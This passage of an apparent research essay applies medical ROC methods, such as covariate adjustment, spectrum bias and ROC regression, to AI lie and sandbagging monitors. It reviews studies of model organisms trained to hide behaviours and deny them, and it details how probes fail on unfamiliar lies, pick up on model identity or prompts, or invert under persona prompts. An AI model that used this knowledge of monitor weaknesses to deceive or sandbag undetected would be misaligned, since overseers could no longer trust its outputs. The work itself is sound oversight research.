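When half of each group is long, the pooled AUROC is 0.596, which understates the monitor's accuracy at either length. Pairs of unequal length now fall equally in both directions, so differences in length act as noise. The average for these pairs is 0.553 (the mean of 0.961 and 0.144), compared with 0.638 for pairs of equal length. Pooling also understates accuracy at an FPR of 1%, where one threshold catches 3.0% of cases and length-specific thresholds catch 3.4%.

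In the bottom row, most of the cases are short, and the monitor appears to perform worse than chance even though its signal is intact, so a developer might well abandon it. This could easily happen if the misbehaving transcripts were curt refusals or one-line lies and the controls were long, helpful answers.

Janes and colleagues illustrate the errors in both directions with a hypothetical marker that is equally accurate at two centres but tends to give higher readings at one. The pooled curve lies above the true one when cases make up 83% of the patients at that centre and 36% at the other, and below it when they make up 50% at both. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* has similar examples with a continuous covariate. In one set, the parameters give an AAUC of 0.72 throughout, while the pooled AUROC is 0.91 if cases have higher covariate values than controls,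 0.70 if the values have the same distribution in both groups, and 0.38 if cases have lower values.

These examples use normal distributions, and real curves may behave less simply. For instance, the pooled and adjusted curves can cross, so that pooling overstates the TPR at one FPR and understates it at another. The only general way to find out how pooling affects a given monitor's measured performance is to calculate both curves.

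### A good score that mostly repeats the covariate

Janes and Pepe insist on separating adjustment from two other analyses that use covariates. One measures the accuracy of a risk score that combines the marker with the covariate, and the other measures how much the marker adds to the covariate alone. Two of their hypothetical markers show why the difference matters.

In both examples, the covariate alone is a good classifier, with a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher in cases than in controls. One marker is weak, with a difference of only 0.5, but is almost uncorrelated with the covariate (a correlation of 0.1). The other has a difference of 1.5, as large as the covariate's own, but has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Janes and Pepe show the results as curves. Their parameters imply these areas:

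| | Weak marker, almost uncorrelated | Strong marker, highly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Marker alone, pooled AUROC | 0.638 | 0.856 |
| Covariate alone | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Marker and covariate combined | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| Marker adjusted for the covariate, AAUC | 0.598 | 0.596 |

The strong marker looks far better than the other on pooled accuracy. After adjustment, the two perform about equally well, because the strong marker mostly repeats information already in the covariate. Combining the marker with the covariate gives a high AUROC in both examples, so if a developer fed length and a probe's score into a classifier and reported an AUROC of 0.862, readers would learn almost nothing about the probe.

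The incremental value is only 0.006 in both cases, although an AAUC of 0.6 is clearly better than chance. The two measures can differ widely because the incremental value also depends on how accurate the covariate is on its own. In the example with short and long transcripts, length alone has an AUROC of 0.800 and the best combination of length and score has 0.844. That monitor adds 0.044, several times as much, although its AAUC is only slightly higher. Janes and Pepe say it is easy to construct examples in which either measure is good and the other poor.

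If the covariate is itself a useful marker, they suggest that it may be better to report the combination or the incremental value. This is a real concession to the pooled view. A hospital that wants to find hallucinated radiology reports, or an operator looking for misuse, may regard length as a legitimate marker, and adjusting for it would then measure something they don't need to know. The case for adjustment is strongest when the covariate comes from how the researchers built the test set, as when all the lies come from one prompt and all the true statements from another, because nobody expects that association to hold outside the test set.

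### PSA after adjustment for age

Janes and Pepe's real example uses blood samples from the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of aspirin and beta-carotene among 22,071 male American doctors who were between 40 and 84 years old in 1982. Each man's blood sample was stored when he enrolled. Over the next 12 years, 429 of the men whose samples were later analysed were diagnosed with prostate cancer. For each of them, the researchers chose three controls within a year of his age who had no such diagnosis in those 12 years, 1,287 in total. Most of the diagnoses came before doctors widely used PSA for screening, which is a strength of the data because a high PSA reading could otherwise have led to the biopsy that made a man a case.

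Janes and Pepe first estimated separate ROC curves for men aged 50, 60 and 70 and found very little difference, so a single age-adjusted curve was a good summary for all three. With thresholds that gave an FPR of 2.5% at every age, PSA detected 18% of the men who were later diagnosed (95% confidence interval 14% to 23%). At an FPR of 5%, it detected 27% (23% to 32%).

These figures are well above the 2.5% and 5% that random flagging would achieve, so PSA carries information about cancer beyond its association with age. But it missed almost three quarters of the cases at an FPR of 5%. Some of the blood samples were taken up to 12 years before diagnosis, which makes the task harder than detecting a cancer that already causes symptoms.

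This study can't be used to estimate how much age inflates PSA's pooled accuracy, because the researchers matched controls to cases by age. Matching removes the inflation but not the noise that the covariate adds to the scores. In the earlier table, for example, when 80% of both groups are long, the pooled AUROC is 0.611 instead of 0.638. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, therefore regard adjustment as essential even in a matched study.

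A more recent study of prostate cancer, *Systematic effects of patient factors and scanner/protocol factors*, gives the AUROC before and after adjustment, though it used a different method. It applied a linear transformation to the scores of an MRI marker to correct for differences between patients and between scanners, then recalculated the ordinary AUROC. Across 1,890 patients, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.74. Among the 343 who had only a systematic biopsy, which samples the prostate in a fixed pattern, it rose from 0.77 to 0.78. The researchers concluded that the effects they had corrected for might be too small to affect the marker's clinical usefulness.

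So adjustment sometimes changes very little. But these medical covariates have modest effects, and length had a far larger effect on some of the Gemini probes. How much adjustment would change a published monitor's AUROC depends on the size of the covariate's effect and how unevenly the covariate is distributed in the test set, and we can't infer either from the PSA results.

### Choices behind a single adjusted figure

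The AROC holds the FPR equal across covariate values and lets the TPR vary. Janes and Pepe think this is appropriate for cancer screening, where a high FPR in one group means many unnecessary biopsies. They also describe the reverse, a curve that holds the TPR equal and averages the FPRs. A safety team might prefer this version if an attacker can choose the length of a prompt, because attacks are then equally likely to get through at every length. The two curves are identical when the covariate has no effect on accuracy, but otherwise a developer has to decide which error rate to equalise.

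The AAUC also depends on the mix of cases when accuracy varies with the covariate. Suppose the invented monitor's signal is 1 for long transcripts and zero for short ones, giving AUROCs of 0.760 and 0.500 respectively. If 80% of cases are long, the AAUC is 0.708. If 20% are long, it is 0.552. Adjustment has removed the effect of comparing long transcripts with short ones, but a developer who publishes only the 0.708 does not reveal that the monitor is useless on short transcripts. Janes and Pepe therefore recommend estimating the covariate-specific curves in this situation and using the AROC to summarise them. They consider the summary particularly useful for comparing markers and in small studies, where there are too few cases to estimate each curve precisely.

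## The case for reporting accuracy by kind of case

A monitor may catch most of the lies that a model tells under instruction but few of those it learned to tell in training. Pooled and adjusted figures both depend on the mix of lies in the test set, and neither shows which kinds of lies the monitor will miss. Supporters of reporting by kind therefore want a separate ROC curve, or at least a separate TPR, for each kind of case. Medical researchers have debated this problem, which they call spectrum bias, since the 1970s.

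### How the choice of patients changes a test's accuracy

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why so many diagnostic tests had seemed promising at first but proved worthless. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer. They observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) recount in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*.

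Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test. In an antenatal clinic, nearly everyone is either definitely pregnant or a friend or relative who very likely isn't. The test will look more accurate there than in the wider community, which includes women in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

Their simulations show how large the effect can be. A person had the disease if an underlying trait exceeded a fixed level, and the test measured that trait with error. In one population, the trait followed a single bell curve, so many people were close to the level, and the test had a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 5%. In another, people fell into two well-separated groups, and the test had a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 1%. In both populations, 20% of people had the disease.

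Accuracy can vary in this way even when researchers take patients as they come. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) covers 366 consecutive adults who had a urine test at an emergency department and walk-in clinic. Before the laboratory ran any tests, the doctors estimated each patient's probability of a urinary tract infection. A rapid dipstick then detected 92% of the infections among the 107 patients with an estimate above 50%, but only 56% of those among the other 259. (The published 95% interval for the second figure, 3% to 79%, probably contains a misprint, since an interval with that upper limit should start near 30%.)

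The dipstick would therefore have a TPR of about 85% in a hospital where 80% of infected patients belong to the first group, and 63% in a hospital where 20% do.

Researchers often widen the gap between cases and controls by recruiting the two groups separately. As UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains, such studies don't begin with people whose disease status is unknown, so they tend to include people whose status is unusually clear. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, estimated the effect from 184 studies of 218 tests. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio:

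[TPR / (1 − TPR)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

Lijmer and colleagues found that odds ratios were 3.0 times as high in studies that compared diseased people with a separate control group as in studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If its odds ratio tripled, a test that catches 80% of cases at an FPR of 10% would appear to catch 92% at the same FPR. If the odds ratio is the same at every threshold, tripling it would make an AUROC of 0.72 appear to be 0.84. Lijmer and colleagues compared different studies rather than randomly assigning designs, so other differences between the studies may account for some of the increase.

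Test sets for lie detectors often have the same design. In Varied Deception, the main test set of Cooney and colleagues, each trivia question appears once with a system prompt that encourages honesty and once with a prompt that induces a lie. This produces clear cases and controls, which may be unrealistically easy to tell apart. However, the factor of three comes from medicine, and there is no particular reason to expect the same number for AI monitors.

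### Real variation and wrong generalisation

A test works better on sicker patients. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer to call this a "spectrum effect" rather than a "bias", because the variation is a real property of the test. An estimate from a narrow group of patients is still valid for that group, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out, but it is a mistake to apply it to a different group.

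Usher-Smith and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a hypothetical family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One report compares infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and gives a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 3%. Another uses the general population, and gives a TPR of 72% and an FPR of 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection according to the first report and a 50% chance according to the second. That difference might well change the decision to prescribe antibiotics.

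Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call any difference in TPR or FPR between groups a spectrum effect. They reserve the term spectrum bias for differences that also change a likelihood ratio, because a doctor who uses the overall ratio will then get the wrong probability. For a positive result, the likelihood ratio is the TPR divided by the FPR, and multiplying the odds of disease before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

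Their data come from 1,781 women who had a cervical smear, then an examination and, if necessary, a biopsy to establish whether they had precancerous changes or cancer.

| Setting | Women with disease | TPR | FPR | Likelihood ratio of a positive smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 70 of 1,320 | 70% | 6% | 12.3 |
| Referral clinic | 285 of 461 | 93% | 40% | 2.3 |

Combining the two settings gives a likelihood ratio of about 8.7. With that ratio, a doctor at the referral clinic would conclude that a woman with a positive smear had a 93% chance of disease, when the clinic's own figures give 79%. A doctor doing routine screening would underestimate the chance, at 33% instead of 41%.

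Part of the difference came from the people reading the slides. When pathologists reread them without knowing the context or the woman's history, the FPR at the referral clinic fell from 40% to 23%, and the setting no longer had an independent effect on the likelihood ratios. A prompted monitor could have the same problem if its input includes a system prompt that makes a lie seem likely. Cooney and colleagues withheld the system prompt from their GPT-5.5 Pro judge.

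The smear results also show why a difference in TPR alone is hard to interpret. If the scores behind the smear readings were normal, with the same spread in women with and without disease, the rates in the table would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 in screening and 0.89 at the referral clinic. Under that assumption, most of the difference in rates between the two settings comes from the threshold, and the smear separates the two groups of women almost equally well in both. An analyst needs a model of the whole ROC curve to find out whether a covariate changes the separation itself.

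### ROC regression

Janes and colleagues describe such a model, in which the ROC curve depends on a covariate Z:

ROC_Z(f) = g(a₀ + a₁g⁻¹(f) + a₂Z + a₃Z·g⁻¹(f))

Here f is the FPR, and ROC_Z(f) is the TPR at that FPR for cases with covariate value Z. The function g turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. It is either Φ, as in the previous section, or the logistic function. The four coefficients have the following meanings:

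- a₀ sets the height of the curve when Z is 0. If g is Φ and the scores are normal, it is the distance between the mean scores of cases and controls, in standard deviations of the case scores.
- a₁ sets the shape of the curve when Z is 0. With normal scores, it is the standard deviation of the controls divided by that of the cases.
- a₂ is the change in height for each unit of Z. A positive value means that the test is more accurate at higher values of Z.
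- a₃ allows the effect of Z to differ between low and high FPRs.

If a₂ and a₃ are both zero, the curve is the same for everyone and the adjusted curve loses nothing by averaging. When g is Φ, the area under each specific curve is

AUROC_Z = Φ((a₀ + a₂Z) / √(1 + (a₁ + a₃Z)²))

To fit the model, the analyst first calculates each case's placement value among comparable controls, as for the adjusted curve. The analyst then chooses several FPRs and records whether each case would be flagged at each one (1) or not (0). A binary regression of these values on g⁻¹(f), Z and their product gives the four coefficients. Because each case contributes several records, the analyst gets the intervals by bootstrapping, refitting the model to many resamples of the data.

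Janes and colleagues applied the model to one of the newborn hearing tests, with age as Z and a₃ fixed at zero. Their estimates were −1.27 for a₀, 0.94 for a₁ and 0.045 for a₂. They plotted the curves for ages 30, 40 and 50, which the paper gives in months, although weeks since conception would make more sense for newborns. The coefficients imply the following accuracy:

| Age | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 20% |
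|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.52 | 24% |
| 40 | 0.65 | 39% |
| 50 | 0.76 | 57% |

On these estimates, the test is almost useless for the youngest babies and fairly good for the oldest, a difference that the single age-adjusted AUC of 0.63 does not show. But the 95% interval for a₂ runs from −0.010 to 0.100, so the data are also compatible with no effect of age. The study included only 149 impaired ears, too few to determine whether age has an effect.

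The two steps of the procedure can use different covariates. This is useful for lie detection because every transcript has a length and a topic, but only cases have a kind of lie, just as only patients can have advanced disease. A developer could standardise scores for length among honest transcripts in the first step, then enter the kind of lie as Z in the second. If Z is 0 for instructed lies and 1 for lies learned in training, the model produces two curves against the same controls, and a₂ measures the difference in height between them.

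Published comparisons of different kinds of lies usually pair each kind with its own set of honest transcripts, so a difference between two AUROCs may come from those controls as well as from the lies.

### Instructed lies and trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to produce 13 model organisms, which are models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Some secretly assumed that the user was a man or a woman, some invented academic citations, and others underperformed on maths questions asked in English. Each described its hidden behaviour in its private reasoning and denied it when asked. Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies where the reasoning showed clear signs that the model believed otherwise.

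Each detector was retrained for every model organism, but always on prompted examples. The table gives the median results for three of the four detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of honest transcripts that the detector does not flag, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
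|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe at the "did you lie?" answer | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, the GPT-5.5 Pro judge, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge had an advantage because it could read the same reasoning they had used to select those lies.

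On trained-in lies, the averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.52, close to chance. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, which evidently suited these models poorly. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. Part of the loss therefore comes from the threshold, and a developer with some labelled examples could recover it.

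The model organisms differ from the prompted liars in both what they lie about and how they came to lie. To separate these effects, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make the original models, which had not been trained to lie, keep the secret about the user's gender. The averaging probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still had balanced accuracy close to chance, so for this secret the subject of the lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its weaker results on the trained models probably reflect the training. Readers of a table with one row for "trained-in lies" would attribute both failures to the same cause.

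### Detectors that meet an unfamiliar lie

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of lie in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, a model under pressure contradicted a fact it had stated when asked neutrally. In others, it agreed with a user's mistake, denied an ability it had, or picked an answer because of a star next to it and then gave a different reason. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied, then tested them on the other half.

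Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training. On other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. More varied training data didn't help. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging, but one trained on a model's denial that it could handle ASCII text problems did transfer to a model that deliberately played bad chess. In both cases, the model pretended to be unable to do something. Hopkins and colleagues found that such surface similarities predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie.

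Kinds of lie also differ in how common they are, which can inflate a combined figure. In the same study, every model lied in more than 76% of sandbagging scenarios, while lie rates stayed below about 32% in the sycophancy settings, where a model agrees with the user against its own stated belief. Suppose someone mixed equal numbers of transcripts from two settings with lie rates of 76% and 32%. A monitor that could recognise the setting but could not tell lies from truths within either one would get an AUROC of 0.72. Hopkins and colleagues avoided the simplest form of this problem by balancing their data between lies and truths.

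The honest transcripts matter too. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, used probes during training to decide which replies a more expensive labeller should check. Probes trained on data from the same dataset as the replies had AUROCs above 0.98 for all models. At a TPR of 90%, their FPRs were below 3% for models with more than a billion parameters. For Qwen models, probes trained on a different dataset, MASK, had FPRs above 30% at the same TPR.

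Changing the source of the text did even more harm. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained some probes on replies written by people or other models, then applied them to on-policy replies. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, these probes flagged more than half of the truthful replies at high TPRs. The researchers held the TPR fixed by moving the threshold, so an operator who saw only the TPR would have had no warning of these false positives.

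### Worse than chance

When given a new kind of lie, some detectors rank honest responses as more likely to be lies than the lies themselves. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues built in 2025 to cover a range of subjects and reasons for lying. In one part, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a fine-tuned model denies knowing the user's gender. The other two put the model in a harmful context, where it either chooses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question or denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

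The table shows results for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. The first column of figures is for a logistic probe trained on other datasets. The second is for a probe trained on half of the same part of the benchmark and tested on the other half. This second probe uses activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

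| Kind of lie | AUROC, probe trained elsewhere | AUROC, probe trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denial of knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

At the default threshold, the probe trained elsewhere flagged 99% of the false claims about the model itself and 0% of the false denials of dangerous knowledge, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Its scores are strongly related to the label in three of the four parts, but in two of those the relationship is reversed. As a result, the four AUROCs average 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from a probe with no signal.

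Reversing the scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but it would also turn 0.84 into 0.16. An operator would have to know which kind of lie to expect, and the monitor is needed because operators don't know that. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original benchmark also reported a below-chance result, 0.12, for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The effect was weaker with Gemma-2-27B, where most probes scored between 0.35 and 0.43.

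Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler explanation may be that the probe learned to treat cautious replies as honest. The lies in this part of the benchmark are denials that resemble refusals, and the honest replies admit to hazardous knowledge, so such a probe would rank the two groups backwards without representing deception. The AUROCs alone can't distinguish these explanations.

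### Hard cases and failed transfer

Low accuracy on one kind of lie can mean that those lies are hard to detect, or that the detector learned the wrong cue from other lies. The medical literature on spectrum effects mostly concerns the first problem. A dipstick reacts to the same chemicals in every patient, but an early infection may produce less of them. A probe's weights, however, depend on the lies in its training data, so one probe may easily detect a lie that another misses.

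One way to distinguish failed transfer from a lack of signal in the activations is to train a new detector on the difficult kind of case and test it on held-out examples. For denials of dangerous knowledge, the improvement from 0.13 to 0.95 indicates failed transfer. For wrong answers in a harmful context in Gemma-2-27B, probes trained on other kinds of case had AUROCs of about 0.5, and even the probe trained on the same kind reached only 0.61. Those lies may leave little trace in the activations that Moustafa and colleagues examined. The Gemma-3 detectors scored 0.95 on familiar lies, which suggests that most of their difficulty with unfamiliar ones was also failed transfer. But even detectors trained on some forms of sycophancy and unfaithful reasoning failed to flag them.

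A high score after retraining shows that something separates the two sets of transcripts, but that something may not be the lie. The new detector may have found a cue peculiar to that dataset, such as a difference in how the questions are worded, which is a reason to be suspicious of the two AUROCs of 1.00. Moustafa and colleagues describe their retrained probe as an optimistic upper bound.

Incorrect labels can look like either problem. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information. They suggest that a model playing a public relations officer may temporarily hold the beliefs of its character, in which case its false statement isn't a lie. A model that chose an answer because of a star may also have no access to that fact when it explains itself. Cooney and colleagues found a similar weakness in earlier model organisms.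 One had supposedly learned that the user was female, but it assumed a male user 23% of the time on questions outside its training data, so a detector that didn't flag the model's denials may have been right.

These diagnoses lead to different decisions. If transfer has failed, a developer can add the missing kind of lie to the training data. If the activations contain little evidence of the lie, more examples won't help much, and the operator needs a different kind of monitor. If the labels are wrong, the low figure may not measure the monitor's performance at all.

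### What separate figures cost

Splitting a test set by kind of case leaves fewer cases for each estimate. Cooney and colleagues used 50 English maths questions to test for lies about sandbagging. If a detector caught 40 of 50 lies, the 95% interval for its TPR would run from 67% to 89%. ROC regression can reduce this problem by using all the cases to estimate the shape of the curve, but it then assumes that the shape is similar across kinds of case.

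Researchers also have to decide what counts as a kind of case. Hopkins and colleagues admit that their categories follow human intuitions about deception and may not match anything in the models. A developer who tries enough groupings will find some where a monitor's accuracy appears to differ between kinds just by chance. A developer can also choose a grouping that hides a real weakness.

In deployment, the operator doesn't know what kind of lie a transcript contains, so they can't set a different threshold for each kind. The most useful separate figures are therefore the TPRs for each kind at one shared threshold, together with the FPR on ordinary traffic. An operator can weight these TPRs by the mix of lies they expect. For example, a monitor that catches 90% of one kind and 30% of another will catch 84% of a mixture with nine parts of the first to one of the second, and 36% if the proportions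 are reversed. An operator who is given only the 84% figure can't work out the two separate rates.

That calculation still requires a guess about the mix, and it leaves out lies that nobody has thought to test. Cooney and colleagues note that researchers have no real examples of the highly capable misaligned models that concern them most. Until they do, the best available estimate of accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of lie comes from leaving whole kinds of lie out of training, as Hopkins and colleagues did. For their detectors, that estimate is closer to 0.70 or 0.75 than to 0.95.

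## Tests that hold the source model and the prompt fixed

A detector that fails on unfamiliar lies may never have learned to recognise lying. If all the lies in its data come from one model or follow one kind of prompt, it can score well by recognising the model or the prompt. To check for this, researchers measure its accuracy again using cases and controls from the same model or with the same prompt.

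### Honest text against honest text

In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues applied this check to sandbagging detectors. The detectors were probes on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a passage), so they didn't need access to the suspected model's activations. Their TPR was 89% (95% interval 82% to 94%) on text from a mixture of models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model.

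Lin and colleagues' probes were also highly accurate at distinguishing one model's honest text from another's. Neither group contains any deception, so the probes must have used something else, which Lin and colleagues conclude was the identity of the model. This result makes it unlikely that the TPR fell only because the threshold no longer suited the scores.

The honest-against-honest comparison is a direct test for a confounder because the covariate varies while the label stays the same. Let C be the probability that an honest transcript from model A scores higher than one from model B. A monitor that ignores the source has a C of 0.5. Now take a monitor that can't detect lies at all, so that each model's lies score just like its honest text. If a share a of the cases and a share b of the controls come from model A, and the rest from model B, then

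pooled AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (C − 0.5)

When every lie comes from A and every honest transcript comes from B, a − b is 1 and the pooled AUROC equals C. C is therefore the AUROC a monitor unable to detect lies would get on such a test set. If C is 0.9, a pooled AUROC of 0.9 is no evidence that the monitor detects lies.

The formula also works for other covariates. In the earlier invented example with long and short transcripts, C is 0.921 and a − b is 0.6, so a monitor with no signal gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.421 = 0.753, the same figure as before.

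The test is easy to run because it doesn't need lies, which are usually the hardest transcripts to collect. But a high C doesn't prove that a monitor can't detect lies, since its score can depend on both the source model and whether the transcript contains a lie. Only the same-model comparison can show whether the monitor detects lies. A C of 0.5 is evidence against a source effect only for the two models compared. C also averages over all thresholds, so a developer should check that both models' honest transcripts have the same FPR at the threshold in use.

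Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, where a trusted model scores another model's work for suspicion. Wrong answers received higher suspicion scores, with a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers on purpose, but an honest model also gives wrong answers when it finds the questions hard. To tell whether the monitor detects sandbagging, a researcher would have to compare its scores for deliberate and honest mistakes.

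In *Same Question, Different Lies*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues propose comparing a model with itself instead. They ask it several paraphrases of one question and measure how far apart the embeddings of its answers are. They reason that a model that lacks an ability is confused in a consistent way, while a model that is pretending has to choose each time how to appear weak. This method had a TPR of 67% at an FPR of 5%, which is lower than 89% but far higher than 2%.

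### One prompt for the true answer and the false one

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the corresponding test for prompts, using probes on activations. Their dataset has 1,486 yes/no questions, each matched with a persona whose beliefs contradict the facts. Of the 15 personas, five are from the real world (such as an astrologer), five are fictional (such as a citizen of the Federation in *Star Trek*) and five are historical (such as an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth). For example, a model playing a conspiracy theorist says that the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, but denies it when answering as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept only questions that all three models they tested answered correctly as an assistant and incorrectly as the persona. Each model answered every question once in each role, which makes 8,916 responses.

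As the first section noted, the system prompt alone predicts the label in this set. To remove that cue, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both answers after the persona's prompt, as though the model had given them, and recorded the activations again, a method they call a shared-persona prefill. They also did this with both answers after the assistant prompt. In each condition, they calculated an AUROC for every persona and averaged the 15 values.

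They tested eight probes from earlier work, plus a version of one that they adapted to chat (the simple-statement probe). The table shows five of these on Llama 3.3 70B, and a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. The DolusChat dataset pairs truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt.

| Probe | What differs between the two classes in training | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, both under assistant prompt | AUROC, both under persona prompt |
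|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, instructions | Instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.438 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | Character tells the truth or deceives | 0.941 | 0.893 | 0.819 |
| Cooney, "did you lie?" | Instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.991 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | Reply is true or false, same prompt | 0.906 | 0.986 | 0.901 |
| Simple statements | Statement is true or false | 0.899 | 0.976 | 0.885 |
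| Von Klinski, new | Answer is true or false, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.976 |

Under the persona prompt, the two probes trained on contrasting instructions ranked answers in the wrong order more often than not. The AUC of one fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and that of the other fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The DolusChat probe's AUC hardly changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, and the simple-statement probe's fell by only 0.014. The training data for these last two probes had no contrast between prompts, so they could not have learned to rely on one.

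This explanation works less well for the Gemma models, where AUROC often fell further. On Gemma 4, the simple-statement probe fell from 0.672 to 0.215 and the "did you lie?" probe from 1.000 to 0.171. On Gemma 3, a probe that Zou and colleagues designed around honesty instructions fell from 0.982 to 0.201. The DolusChat probe's AUROC rose by about 0.05 on both models.

### Why the fall is not a pure adjusted estimate

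The shared-persona prefill removes the prompt as a cue but reverses two others, likelihood and obedience. In the original data, the true answer was more likely than the matching false answer under the model's own probabilities in 83.1% of pairs, so a probe could have done fairly well by tracking likelihood. Under the persona prompt, the true answer is the unlikely one, because the model gave the false answer when it played that role. The true answer also goes against the instruction to adopt the persona. A probe that tracks likelihood or obedience will therefore rank the answers backwards, even if it never responded to the prompt itself.

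The assistant-prompt column helps to separate these effects. It also holds the prompt fixed, but likelihood and obedience still favour the true answer. Under the assistant prompt, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe lost 0.043 AUROC, compared with 0.424 under the persona prompt, and the "did you lie?" probe gained 0.090. Across all nine earlier probes, the mean AUROC was 0.756 with the original prompts, 0.778 with both answers under the assistant prompt, and 0.642 with both under the persona prompt. Most of the probes therefore scored well on this dataset without the difference between prompts. Zou and colleagues' probe is an exception on Llama, where its AUROC fell from 0.921 to 0.602 under the assistant prompt but only to 0.824 under the persona prompt.

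Neither column is the AAUC with the system prompt as the covariate. Computing that requires comparing each false answer with true answers that the model gave spontaneously in the same role, and this dataset has none.

### Likelihood, belief and obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues also built three small test sets, each of which sets truth against one possible cue:

- Likelihood: the model plays a quiz that awards points for false answers. After 16 rounds, most of them with false answers, the model gives a false answer to the next question a much higher probability than the true one.
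- Persona belief: the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt says that the reply may agree or disagree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt demands a number in square brackets. The false answer is in square brackets and the true one is in parentheses. Other examples swap the two kinds of bracket.

The probes did worst on compliance. Eight of the nine earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4 on Llama, including 0.170 for Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' instruction probe and 0.032 for the DolusChat probe. The ninth reached 0.956, but its scores were inverted on the original data. Fewer probes did poorly on the likelihood set, where the "did you lie?" probe and the simple-statement probe both had AUROCs of 1.000 and the instruction probe had 0.399.

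The 0.032 result shows that obedience outweighs truth in the DolusChat probe's scores on these examples. It does not mean that the probe would get almost everything wrong in use, because obedience always predicts the opposite of the label in this test set, which is as artificial as a set where it always predicts the label. The same probe scored 0.901 on the personas, where the true answer also disobeys the prompt, so its response to a formatting rule evidently doesn't carry over to every kind of instruction.

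The three cues don't explain all the failures either. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe had AUROCs of at least 0.990 on all three test sets, but only 0.171 under the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign of other, undiscovered confounders.

Researchers also disagree about what these probes should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. But a model playing a flat-earther, like Hopkins and colleagues' public relations officer, may not be lying. If it isn't, a probe that follows the persona's beliefs is working correctly. That may excuse some of the low figures, but it is a weaker excuse for the "did you lie?" probe on Llama, which had an AUROC of 0.993 when truth ran against Nora's private belief and 0.141 when it ran against the formatting rule.

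### A true and a false reply in the same scenario

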